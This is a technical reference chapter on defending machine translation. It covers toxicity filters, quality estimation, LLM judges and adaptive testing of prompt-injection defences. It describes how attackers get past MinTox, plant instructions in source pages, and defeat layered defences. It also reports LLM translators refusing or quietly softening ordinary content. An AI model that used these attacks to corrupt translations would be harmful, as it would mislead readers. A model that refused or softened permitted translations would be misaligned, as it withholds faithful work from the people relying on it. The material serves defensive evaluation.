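Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) presented a filter called MinTox in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. MinTox works during translation, so developers can add it without retraining the model.

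1. Translate the sentence normally with beam search.
2. Run ETOX, the word-list detector, on the translation. If it finds nothing, return the translation.
3. If it finds a toxic word, run ETOX on the source. If the source is toxic too, return the translation unchanged.
4. If only the translation is toxic, repeat the beam search with the flagged word forbidden. At each step, the system drops any candidate that would complete that word.

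Because of the source check, MinTox leaves a correctly translated insult alone when ETOX recognises the insult on both sides.

In this invented example, the source is "My uncle is a lanky man" and the target language's word list contains the word for "silly". The table gives the candidate translations in English.

| Candidate | Probability | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| My uncle is a silly man | 0.40 | Best, but flagged | Forbidden |
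| My uncle is a tall, thin man | 0.35 | Second | Returned |
| My uncle is a dishonest man | 0.10 | Third | Second |

The translation is correct because the model's second choice happened to be right. If the last two probabilities were swapped, MinTox would produce a translation that describes the uncle as dishonest, and ETOX would not flag it.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested MinTox on SeamlessM4T, a Meta model that translates speech and text. The table shows the share of outputs that ETOX flagged, without and with the filter. The averages cover only the language directions in which the model added toxicity.

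| Task | Ordinary sentences, into English | Ordinary sentences, from English | HolisticBias, from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | 0.223% → 0.014% | 0.488% → 0.082% | 0.231% → 0.031% |
| Speech to speech | 0.223% → 0.119% | 0.356% → 0.268% | 0.144% → 0.073% |
| Text to speech | 0.385% → 0.177% | 0.402% → 0.304% | 0.101% → 0.075% |

The researchers summarise this as a reduction of roughly 25% to 95%. The filter worked much better on text output than on speech. SeamlessM4T produces speech by writing a translation and then converting it to sound in two more steps, and the ban applies only to the writing. The researchers also had to transcribe the speech before ETOX could check it, which adds errors.

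BLEU fell by at most 0.03 points in these tests. This is weak evidence about the quality of the repaired sentences, because MinTox changes fewer than one translation in 200, and even severe damage to those would barely change the average over all translations.

Another problem with the results on ordinary sentences is that the sentences come from a spoken version of FLORES, where real added toxicity is very rare. When García Gilabert and colleagues checked the few FLORES translations that ETOX had flagged in six languages, they found no real added toxicity. On this kind of text, MinTox may mostly have been replacing harmless words, with each replacement counted as a success.

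HolisticBias gives better evidence, because native speakers read the flagged speech-to-text translations in two languages, before and after filtering, and confirmed that most of the flags were correct.

| | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before MinTox | 232 | 856 |
| Of these, really toxic | 231 | 826 |
| Still toxic and flagged after MinTox | 21 | 59 |
| Still toxic but no longer flagged | 1 | 17 |

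MinTox removed about 90% of the confirmed toxicity in both languages. In 17 of the Catalan failures, the model produced the banned word again using different tokens. This was possible because the ban covers only one way of splitting a word into tokens, and most words can be split in several ways.

Removing the toxic word often left the translation wrong. In a separate test with an NLLB text model, the Spanish translation of "redneck mother" changed from a stupid mother to a dishonest one after the ban. A Russian translation of "mute" changed from an insult to the word for "deaf". SeamlessM4T's second translation of "hearing-impaired" into Catalan mentioned a herring. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that much added toxicity occurs because the model hasn't learned a rare word's meaning, and banning the toxic output doesn't fix that.

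They also tried banning the whole word list during the second search. This removed every flag on ordinary speech translated into English and about half of the remaining flags in the other direction. It also lowered BLEU by 0.5 and 1.0 points and took more computing time, so they banned only the flagged word.

### Changing the decoder's attention

ReSeTOX, an earlier method by García Gilabert and colleagues, makes toxic words less likely instead of forbidding them. As a decoder generates a translation, it stores a key and a value for each token, both of which are lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much weight later steps give the token, and the value is the information they take from it. When a detector finds toxicity in the partial translation, ReSeTOX slightly changes the stored keys and values and recalculates the next token.

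It chooses the change by taking one gradient step on a loss with two parts:

loss = α × toxicity term + (1 − α) × faithfulness term

toxicity term = −Σ p′(k) log θ(k)

faithfulness term = Σ p′(k) log [p′(k) / p(k)]

In these formulas, p(k) is the original probability of token k and p′(k) is its probability after the change. The detector's scores determine θ(k), which is higher for tokens that keep the sentence clean. The toxicity term falls as probability moves to clean tokens, while the faithfulness term rises as the new probabilities move away from the originals. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

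Suppose only two tokens are possible, a toxic one with a probability of 0.6 and a clean one with 0.4. With detector scores of 1 and 0, the method's formula gives them θ values of about 0.27 and 0.73. If α is 0.5, the loss is 0.46. Shifting the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7 lowers the toxicity term from 0.91 to 0.61 but raises the faithfulness term from 0 to 0.18. The loss falls to 0.40, and the clean token is now the more likely one. In practice, one gradient step may move the probabilities less than this, and the toxic word can then remain in the output.

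On HolisticBias sentences whose translations had contained added toxicity, ReSeTOX reduced the number of flags by an average of 57% across 164 languages. It also kept 99.5% of the BLEU score, but García Gilabert and colleagues measured that on FLORES, where there was almost no added toxicity to remove, so the figure shows that ReSeTOX rarely disturbs harmless translations. On the HolisticBias sentences in six languages, similarity in meaning between source and translation fell to about 95% of its original level.

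The researchers also checked whether the method reduces toxicity or only evades the detector it uses. When ETOX guided the changes, ETOX flags fell by 66%, and toxicity measured with Detoxify, a classifier that doesn't use word lists, fell by 59%. This is good evidence that the reduction was real, although it covers only those six languages.

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared MinTox and ReSeTOX on the same NLLB model. On HolisticBias, MinTox removed about 93% of the flagged toxicity and ReSeTOX removed 43%. Estimated translation quality fell from 3.99 to 3.73 with MinTox and to 3.33 with ReSeTOX. MinTox also needs less computation because it doesn't calculate gradients.

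Both methods require control over how the model chooses tokens. An operator who runs an open language model can forbid words in the same way, but one who rents a model and receives only finished text usually can't.

### What Seamless used, and what a second detector found

Meta's *Seamless* systems of late 2023 combined MinTox with filtering of lopsided training pairs. *Seamless* reports results for its main model from two detectors, and the results differ widely. These are the rates for speech-to-text translation, without and with MinTox.

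| Test | ETOX | MuTox |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences, into English | 0.10% → 0.02% | 0.27% → 0.25% |
| Ordinary sentences, from English | 0.37% → 0.08% | 0.41% → 0.39% |
| HolisticBias, from English | 0.10% → 0.02% | 2.84% → 2.81% |

Measured with ETOX, MinTox removed about 80% of the added toxicity. Measured with MuTox, which classifies whole sentences, it removed 1–7%. ETOX overstates the benefit because MinTox uses ETOX to decide which words to forbid. MuTox may understate it, because some of its flags are false alarms that no filter could fix. The two columns also cover different sets of languages. The true reduction is probably between the two figures, so a defender shouldn't plan on 80%.

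The Seamless team also asked bilingual employees to provoke serious errors. In 438 attempts with text output, they found 93. Toxicity was the largest category, with 35 cases. The others included 14 wrong numbers or units, 11 reversals of meaning or emotion, 8 wrong names and 8 faulty instructions. Across text and speech, only about a quarter of the toxicity errors added toxicity, while almost half deleted it and the rest changed its intensity. If those proportions hold for text alone, a filter for added toxicity was aimed at roughly 9 of the 93 errors.

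### How an attacker gets past a toxicity filter

The tests of MinTox and ReSeTOX used ordinary sentences and HolisticBias templates, and nobody tried to defeat the filter. The designs of both methods still show where an attack would succeed.

MinTox stops checking as soon as ETOX finds a toxic word in the source. An attacker can therefore switch it off by including one mild insult in the source, and the translation can then contain any amount of abuse. An ordinary user who quotes a single rude word in a forum post also loses protection against a much worse mistranslation.

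Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest using word alignment to match toxic words in the translation with those in the source, so that the system could forbid only the unmatched ones. Comparing the number of toxic words on each side would be simpler, but an attacker could replace a mild insult with a vicious one without changing the count. The measure of degree that Alastruey and colleagues use for evaluation could catch that replacement, though they did not test it as a live filter.

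An attacker can also get past the word list by choosing abuse that isn't on it. Even without an attacker, the second search can produce unlisted abuse. In one Russian example, MinTox made the model use the same insult with a different grammatical ending, and the list did not include that form. Running the filter again on its own output would catch some replacements that are on the list, but not unlisted ones like this.

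A toxicity filter can't catch a politely worded false claim or a changed number, such as "5 mg" translated as "50 mg". The operator has to compare the translation's meaning with the source's to catch these errors.

### Translating back

The most familiar way to check a translation into a language one can't read is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. If "5 mg" comes back as "50 mg", at least one of the two translations is wrong.

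Translating the output back into the source language can introduce new errors, which can make a good translation look bad or hide a bad one. If the same poisoned model translates in both directions, it may have learned to link the false phrase with the true one and so restore the original wording. Using a separate model reduces that risk, but if it is a language model, it can also follow an instruction that survived in the first translation.

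Evidence that back-translation helps is thin. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of how translators use automatic error highlighting, cites earlier research titled "Backtranslation feedback improves user confidence in MT, not quality." The finding in that title concerns people who see the back-translation, so it doesn't rule out an automatic comparison. But it is a reason for caution about showing readers a back-translation as reassurance, since a wrong translation that looks verified may do more harm than one they distrust.

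### Estimating quality without a reference

Quality estimation uses only the source and the translation to predict how people would rate the translation, so a live service can use it on every sentence.

Alastruey and colleagues compared several estimators with human ratings in 77 language directions. Their own model, BLASER 3, had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that it ordered the translations exactly as people did. MetricX-24 averaged 0.47 and xCOMET 0.43. BLASER 3 did better on translations into English (0.65) than out of English (0.46). Estimators with this level of accuracy are useful for comparing systems, but a filter has to judge single sentences and would often judge them wrongly.

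The researchers also found that the metrics often failed to detect when a translation was in the wrong language. They fixed much of this by multiplying each score by a language identifier's confidence that the output was in the requested language. For BLASER 3, this raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.52 on a related test. A language check takes little compute and would also catch some hijacked outputs, such as an English answer in place of a Turkish translation.

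Single wrong words are harder for metrics to detect. In one of the team's examples, a Swedish sentence about cucumbers became an English sentence about tomatoes. The metrics scored it much higher than people did because nearly everything else was right. An attacker who changes one price benefits for the same reason. The metrics agreed with people about obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings in most of the cases the team examined.

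Other studies also find that quality scores miss small errors.

- *M²PO* (2025) tested estimators on real translations that people had marked for hallucinations and omissions. When the test included partial omissions, the performance of one leading estimator fell by 11.6 points and that of xCOMET by 10.8.
- *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used texts about one person or thing. Systems with high estimated quality still often produced translations that seemed to refer to more than one.
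- *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which looks for discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, cites a test in which a strong estimator missed removed negations and antonyms.

Names may be a particular weakness. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested metrics that compare a translation with a human reference. They left each translation unchanged, corrupted the reference, and checked whether the score fell. When they swapped the names in the reference, the score rose in 27% of cases with the largest xCOMET model and in 23% with the largest MetricX-24. When they added or removed a negation, it rose in only 7% and 4% of cases. This evidence is indirect because a live filter has no reference. Still, if these models miss a wrong name when they have a correct sentence to compare, they may well miss one when they don't.

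A more direct approach is to train a detector for critical errors, which are changes that could affect someone's health, safety, money or legal position. *INVAR-Agri* reports that the best English to German system in a 2021 competition reached a correlation of 0.55 with human labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) applies language models to the same task and recommends that people continue to oversee the results.

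Simple rules may be the best defence for numbers. A program can extract every number and unit from the source and the translation and compare them, and *INVAR-Agri* cites research in which such rules found errors with high precision. They would catch the change from 5 mg to 50 mg however fluent the sentence was. The program has to allow for numbers written as words and for different decimal signs and calendars, without being too lenient. A rule that ignored currency symbols would miss an error that Alastruey and colleagues mention, in which a coffee that costs 5 euros in a Swedish sentence costs $5 in the English translation.

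### Language models as judges

A language model is the most flexible of these checks because it can compare a source with its translation and describe any difference. In *M²PO*'s tests, a metric based on a language model correlated well with human labels for hallucination (0.77), and partial errors barely affected it. The errors were accidental, so the result may not hold for falsehoods that an attacker has made to look natural.

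The operator's instructions to the judge matter a great deal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In one case, a user had asked for a French sentence praising smoking to be translated into Chinese. One judge, YuFeng-XGuard, apparently treated translation as a harmless task and ignored the content, while another, MD-Judge, flagged the content as unsafe. Neither approach suits a translation service, because a judge that passes all translations will miss added abuse, and one that checks only the output will block faithful translations of things people really said. The service should give the judge both the source text and the translation, and ask what has changed.

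Judges also do worse in languages with little training data. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether posts translated into English were toxic. Ordinary classifiers did better on the same translations in six of seven such languages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its developers translated harmful English requests to train a multilingual safety classifier, and used a language model to reject translations that had softened the request. This is one of the few automatic checks for deleted toxicity. But in a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. A live service that used the same check to block translations would have withheld almost all of its Amharic output.

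*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a language-model translator that checks its output for problems such as missing passages and untranslated source text, and can then release the output, replace it, try again or switch to a fallback. The evaluation tests whether each alarm leads to the right action, but not how often the alarms are correct. Trying again is a sensible first response to an uncertain alarm, because if the alarm is false, the retry uses some computing time but the reader still gets a translation.

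### When the translator refuses

Safety training gives some language-model translators a filter that most operators did not choose, which refuses or softens offensive text.

This began before the current models. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations of FLORES sentences (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). All touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing or racial stereotypes, although FLORES consists of formal, factual text. The target language also mattered. An English sentence about an apartment exploding as an official arrived was translated into Polish, but the filter blocked the Czech translation.

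Social media posts cause more refusals. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, from December 2025, Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate up to 8% of the posts in two sets when given guidelines to preserve profanity. Without the guidelines, it refused at most 3% in any set. With them, it refused at most 4% in two other sets, one made up of football tweets and one whose compilers had removed explicit content.

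An operator who asks for faithful translations may therefore get fewer of them. However, Tower-7B, which is tuned for translation, did not refuse in this way. In *Translate, then Detect*, people checked a sample of posts that the original Llama model had refused and found that a version fine-tuned for translation had translated all of them.

Gemma-2-9B caused a less visible problem by choosing softer words. In one French post, the writer complained in vulgar terms about being woken up. Gemma called this a "rough awakening" in English, and kept the vulgarity only when given guidelines. COMET scored the polite version 72.7 and the vulgar one 73.0, so a quality score would hardly have revealed the difference. The guidelines were meant to stop Gemma from deleting toxicity, but they sometimes made it add swear words that were not in the source.

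Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, or when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political views. Rewriting is a different task from translation, but if translation systems behave similarly, the people who face the worst abuse would be the least likely to get it translated.

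An explicit refusal is easier to handle than silent softening, because the service can pass the text to an encoder-decoder model. But the service has to recognise the refusal first. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a search for English phrases missed a refusal written in Swahili. In *Translate, then Detect*, a detector trained to find refusals was right about every Thai and German case that people checked, but about only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones.

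### Who needs the abuse translated

Moderators have the most direct need for accurate translations of toxic text. If a platform translates posts into English before running a toxicity classifier, and the translator outputs an apology instead of translating a violent threat, the classifier receives a polite sentence and passes the post. The worst posts are therefore the most likely to get through. In court, whether someone threatened to kill or to harm may decide which offence they committed. Reporters have to quote what a politician or soldier actually said, and *MultiSlav* mentions news as a use for which blocked translations matter. Someone who receives a threat in a foreign language needs to know that they are being threatened.

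The principle of faithful translation in *No Language Left Behind* supports these readers. García Gilabert, Alastruey and their colleagues share the opposing view that added toxicity matters more to users. This view is reasonable because added toxicity turns up in harmless messages, where nobody expects it, and can make an innocent author appear to have insulted the reader. Also, most people who translate a menu or a message from a relative will never need a threat translated accurately.

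But users' reactions are a biased source of evidence. Readers can complain about an insult even if they don't know the source language, but they see no reason to complain when a threat has been translated as a polite request. Developers would therefore hear more about added toxicity even if deleted toxicity were just as common and harmful. The *Seamless* tests don't establish which error is more common, either. Deleted toxicity outnumbered added toxicity by about two to one in the main model, but the proportions were reversed in a sister model, which the testers had given different inputs.

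The two aims conflict less than the dispute suggests. A filter that acts only when the source is harmless can reduce added toxicity without removing insults that are in the source. The aims conflict when the detector misses an insult in the source, for example because it is misspelled. MinTox would then forbid the correct word in the translation and remove toxicity that the source contains. This is most likely in slang, dialect and languages with poor word lists.

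A service for the general public can reasonably run such a filter, particularly if it lets readers turn the filter off and shows them when it has changed something. For moderators and courts, the filter should be off by default. They also need any text the system refuses to translate to go to another model or a human translator, so that it is never treated as harmless because of the refusal.

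## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Testers tried most of the defences described so far against accidental errors or attacks fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the tester knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure, as a real attacker can. This gives a much better idea of how well the defence will work in use.

### Running an adaptive test

The first step is to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* does this for an assistant that reads a user's email. The attacker wants the assistant to send out private information. They can plant text in an email but can't change the user's request, and they don't know in advance what the private information is. They see only the model's output or, in a stronger version of the attack, some of its probabilities too.

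Suppose a seller wants a translation service's English version of a Turkish product page to promise a guarantee that the original doesn't offer. The seller controls the page but not the operator's prompt, knows which detectors and filters the service uses, and can translate drafts privately before publishing one.

The seller may not know which prompt or language pair a reader's translation service will use. Google's researchers faced similar uncertainty, so they tuned each attack on invented conversations and measured its success on other conversations. A translation tester can likewise tune an attack on some pages and language pairs and measure it on others. An attack that also works on the others is more serious, because anyone could paste it into their own page.

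The next step is to fix the number of attempts the attacker gets. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how much this number matters. In this study of chatbots, attackers tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many they got.

| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
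| Adapts, but never sees the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adapts and sees the replies | 72 | 48 |

With ten attempts per request, the attacker who saw the replies succeeded against the layered defence more than four times as often as the fixed prompts did. The attacker who saw no replies achieved most of that increase too. A translation service therefore shouldn't expect much protection from hiding why it rejected a text.

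The attack should be optimised against the whole defended system, including the prompt, the detectors, the model and the output filter. Text optimised against the model alone may not get past the output filter, and changes that help it evade a detector may stop it from manipulating the translation. The test should also cover any fallback. If the service sends suspicious texts to an encoder-decoder model, an attacker could trigger the detector on purpose and attack that model with altered input.

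An evaluation should report attack success, translation quality on clean text and over-refusal together, because a service can reduce attack success to zero by refusing everything. The layered chatbot defence raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% for one model and from 8.0% to 25.6% for another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends comparing the usefulness of the defended and undefended systems and measuring the extra computation. For translation, the evaluation should also report the share of harmless instructions that the system leaves out of its output.

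Evaluations should report a separate success rate for each of the attacker's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an average success rate of 57% across goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. An average that combined mistranslated greetings with mistranslated doses would be just as hard to interpret.

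Finally, testers should repeat the search after each repair, because blocking the texts that worked does not show that the defence will stop others. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but one that testers developed for the new version succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

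Old attacks are still worth keeping as a quick check that a later change hasn't undone a repair. Attacks that succeed against the most robust systems are especially useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and successfully attacked each of 13 leading models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common.

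### Why a fixed test gives only a lower bound

A scanner is the quickest way to begin. garak, an open-source scanner for language models, has probes that place an instruction in a text for translation and then search the output for a particular phrase. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a result for the English-to-French probe, on which Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 55 of 256 attempts (21.5%).

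An attacker could copy the most successful text from such a probe, so they can do at least as well as that text. They may do better with a text that the probe lacks:

success of the best attack in the test set ≤ success of the best attack available to the attacker

A poor result reveals a weakness, but a good result doesn't show that the system is safe. The average success rate over a test set can be misleading. If one attack text out of 100 always works and the others never do, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds that text will succeed every time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the highest success rate in each set of attacks.

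Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can tune a defence to the texts in them. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that those which worked on one set of tests often failed on others. Like a scanner, the WMT 2024 suite doesn't adapt when an attack fails, and it submits each of its five fixed formats only once.

Even the lower bound holds only if the attacks counted as successes really succeeded. Some of the 201 failures counted against Kimi may be faithful translations that left a quoted English phrase unchanged, so a tester should read a sample of them. garak's *FAQ* says its scores are not scientifically valid and warns against comparing scores from different probes.

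### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The BASIS detector missed 0.6% of ordinary attacks in one test and 24% in its worst adaptive test. The table applies the formula to both rates and to one in between.

| Attempts | 0.6% per attempt | 6% per attempt | 24% per attempt |
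|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6% | 24% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 46% | 94% |
| 100 | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Repeated attempts at an attack are seldom independent. When CAISI tried each attack on five goals 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the figure would have been almost 100%. It was lower because some goals were much harder than others, and repetition helps little when an attack almost always works or almost never does. With standard beam search, resubmitting an identical text is usually pointless because the system will normally produce the same translation.

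An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work. The 45% in the table is therefore a rough guide to the risk over 100 attempts, which could be higher or lower. In translation, the attacker can keep all the failed attempts as private drafts, so readers may see only the one that worked.

### Small samples

Adaptive attacks take a lot of computing time, so testers often run only a few. Suppose a tester makes 50 independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 50 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

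(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

In three of the four adaptive tests of BASIS, the attacker had no successes in 50 attempts. Those results are encouraging, but they can't rule out a success rate near 6%, which would give an attacker a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the fourth test, the attacker succeeded 12 times in 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 38%.

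Showing that the attack success rate is below 0.6% would take about 500 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The attempts also have to differ from each other, because 50 small variations on one idea provide much less evidence than 50 separate ideas.

### Stacking filters

Two filters multiply their protection only if they fail independently. In general,

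share of attacks that pass both = share that pass the first × share of those that also pass the second

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 pass the first filter. If the second fails independently, it misses 10 of those, so 1% of attacks get through. If both filters look for similar phrases, the second might miss 80 of the 100, so 8% get through. Using two filters also increases false alarms. If each independently blocks 2% of clean texts, together they block almost 4%.

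Defences that look different can fail against the same attack. The layered chatbot study found that its input defences all depended on the model following an instruction about how to treat the prompt. Tags, reminders and warnings in a translation prompt have the same weakness, so an attack that makes the model ignore one of them may defeat the others.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that depend on different mechanisms, preferably ones that attackers can't easily change, such as where a text came from or whether two models' outputs differ. A translation service could compare the language model's output with that of an encoder-decoder model, and use ordinary code to check that the numbers in the source and the translation match. An injected instruction that manipulates the language model's output would have no effect on the code, but the code would miss a false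 guarantee that contains no number.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is good evidence for checks outside the model. The researchers tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from the responses. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter in ordinary code prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks. The defences only had to keep secrets, though, and searching for a known secret is much easier than searching for every possible false translation. A translation service could use such a filter to protect confidential parts of its prompt, but would need other checks that the translation has the right meaning.

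When a system uses two filters, an adaptive attacker can look for texts that pass both. The filters may then fail together, even if their failures appear unrelated on ordinary attacks, so the tester should attack the combination and measure how often texts pass both filters instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

### What the published tests covered

The table shows how researchers tested this reference's main defences, and on which tasks. It also includes a method from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021), which detects backdoors by estimating the probability of the source text given the output.

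| Defence | Tested by | Accidental errors | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter for training data | NLLB Team | Translation | No | No |
| MinTox | Costa-jussà and colleagues | Translation | No | No |
| ReSeTOX | García Gilabert and colleagues | Translation | No | No |
| DOA | Wang and colleagues | No | Translation | No |
| Source probability check | *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* | No | Translation, dialogue | No |
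| Altered outputs to spoil copies | Wallace and colleagues | No | Translation | Partly, on translation |
| Audio processing | Liu and colleagues | No | Speech translation | No |
| Fine-tuning for translation | Miceli-Barone and Sun | No | Translation | No |
| JATMO | Suri and McCrae | No | Summarisation | Partly, on summarisation |
| Further training after SecAlign | Hermon and colleagues | No | Translation and three other tasks | No |
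| Prompt wording | Qin and colleagues | No | Translation and three other tasks | One prompt, on sentiment classification |
| BASIS | Qin and colleagues | No | Translation and three other tasks | Sentiment classification |

Wallace and colleagues repeated their attack on the defended system, but their attacker did nothing to counter the altered translations. An attacker who knew about the defence might, for example, have tried to detect and discard them. Suri and McCrae used an automated tool, which is closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed list is.

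None of these defences has had a full adaptive test on translation. BASIS has the strongest evidence that it can resist adaptive attackers, though on an easier task than translation.

Results for other language-model defences suggest caution about the untested translation defences. When researchers in 2025 and 2026 let attackers adapt to published defences, the attackers defeated nearly all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences it tested, although most of the 12 had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

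Those defences protected chatbots and software agents, so the percentages don't carry over directly to translation. An attacker who needs one exact false sentence in a faithful-looking translation may have a harder task than one who wants any harmful answer. But translation was the weakest of the four tasks that Qin and colleagues tested. Only adaptive tests on translation can show whether attackers would do equally well there.

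### The case for imperfect layers

Developers who use these defences generally accept that they will sometimes fail. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't a problem that developers can solve once and then leave. Google's security teams instead treat it as continuous work:

1. Find new attacks through staff testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports.
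2. Reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue.
3. Generate variations on it, and keep some of them out of the training data for testing.
4. Update rules, prompts, detectors and the model itself.
5. Run simulated attacks with and without the new defence to measure its effect.

Google can change simple rules faster than it can retrain a model, so a rule can block a newly discovered attack while the slower repairs are under way. Gavish reports that hardening the model has made attacks less successful without harming its normal work, but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement.

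Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) sets out the economic argument. Each layer makes an attack more difficult and expensive, and pushes attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to detect. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then under the same independence assumption as before

expected cost of a successful attack = c / p

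An attacker needs about four attempts on average at a success rate of 24%, and about 167 at 0.6%. Needing 167 attempts might deter someone who writes each text by hand for a small gain, but not someone with an automated tool and free access to the service. Per-user translation limits make repeated attempts harder, but they do nothing against an attacker who can run a copy of the system privately.

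A defence can prevent many attacks without being unbeatable, and casual attackers won't necessarily match the high success rate of determined researchers. But layered defences that deter a dishonest seller may not deter someone who wants to change the translation of a politician's statement during an election, because the possible gain is much larger.

Limiting what the system can do reduces the harm from attacks that succeed. Google's assistant asks the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and removes suspicious links from its answers. A dedicated translation system can have stricter limits, since it doesn't need to send email, open files or store other users' texts. If the operator also keeps passwords and private data out of the prompt, a hijacked system has no secrets to reveal and can't take actions such as sending email. The service can also remove any link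 that doesn't appear in the source text.

These limits work better against theft than against deception. The translator still has to show text to a reader, and a false guarantee or dose in that text can do harm even if the translator has no other access. Google's assistant displays a security notice when it has blocked malicious instructions, and a translation service could do the same. But the service can only show a notice if it detects the attack, so someone who reads both languages should also check texts with serious consequences.
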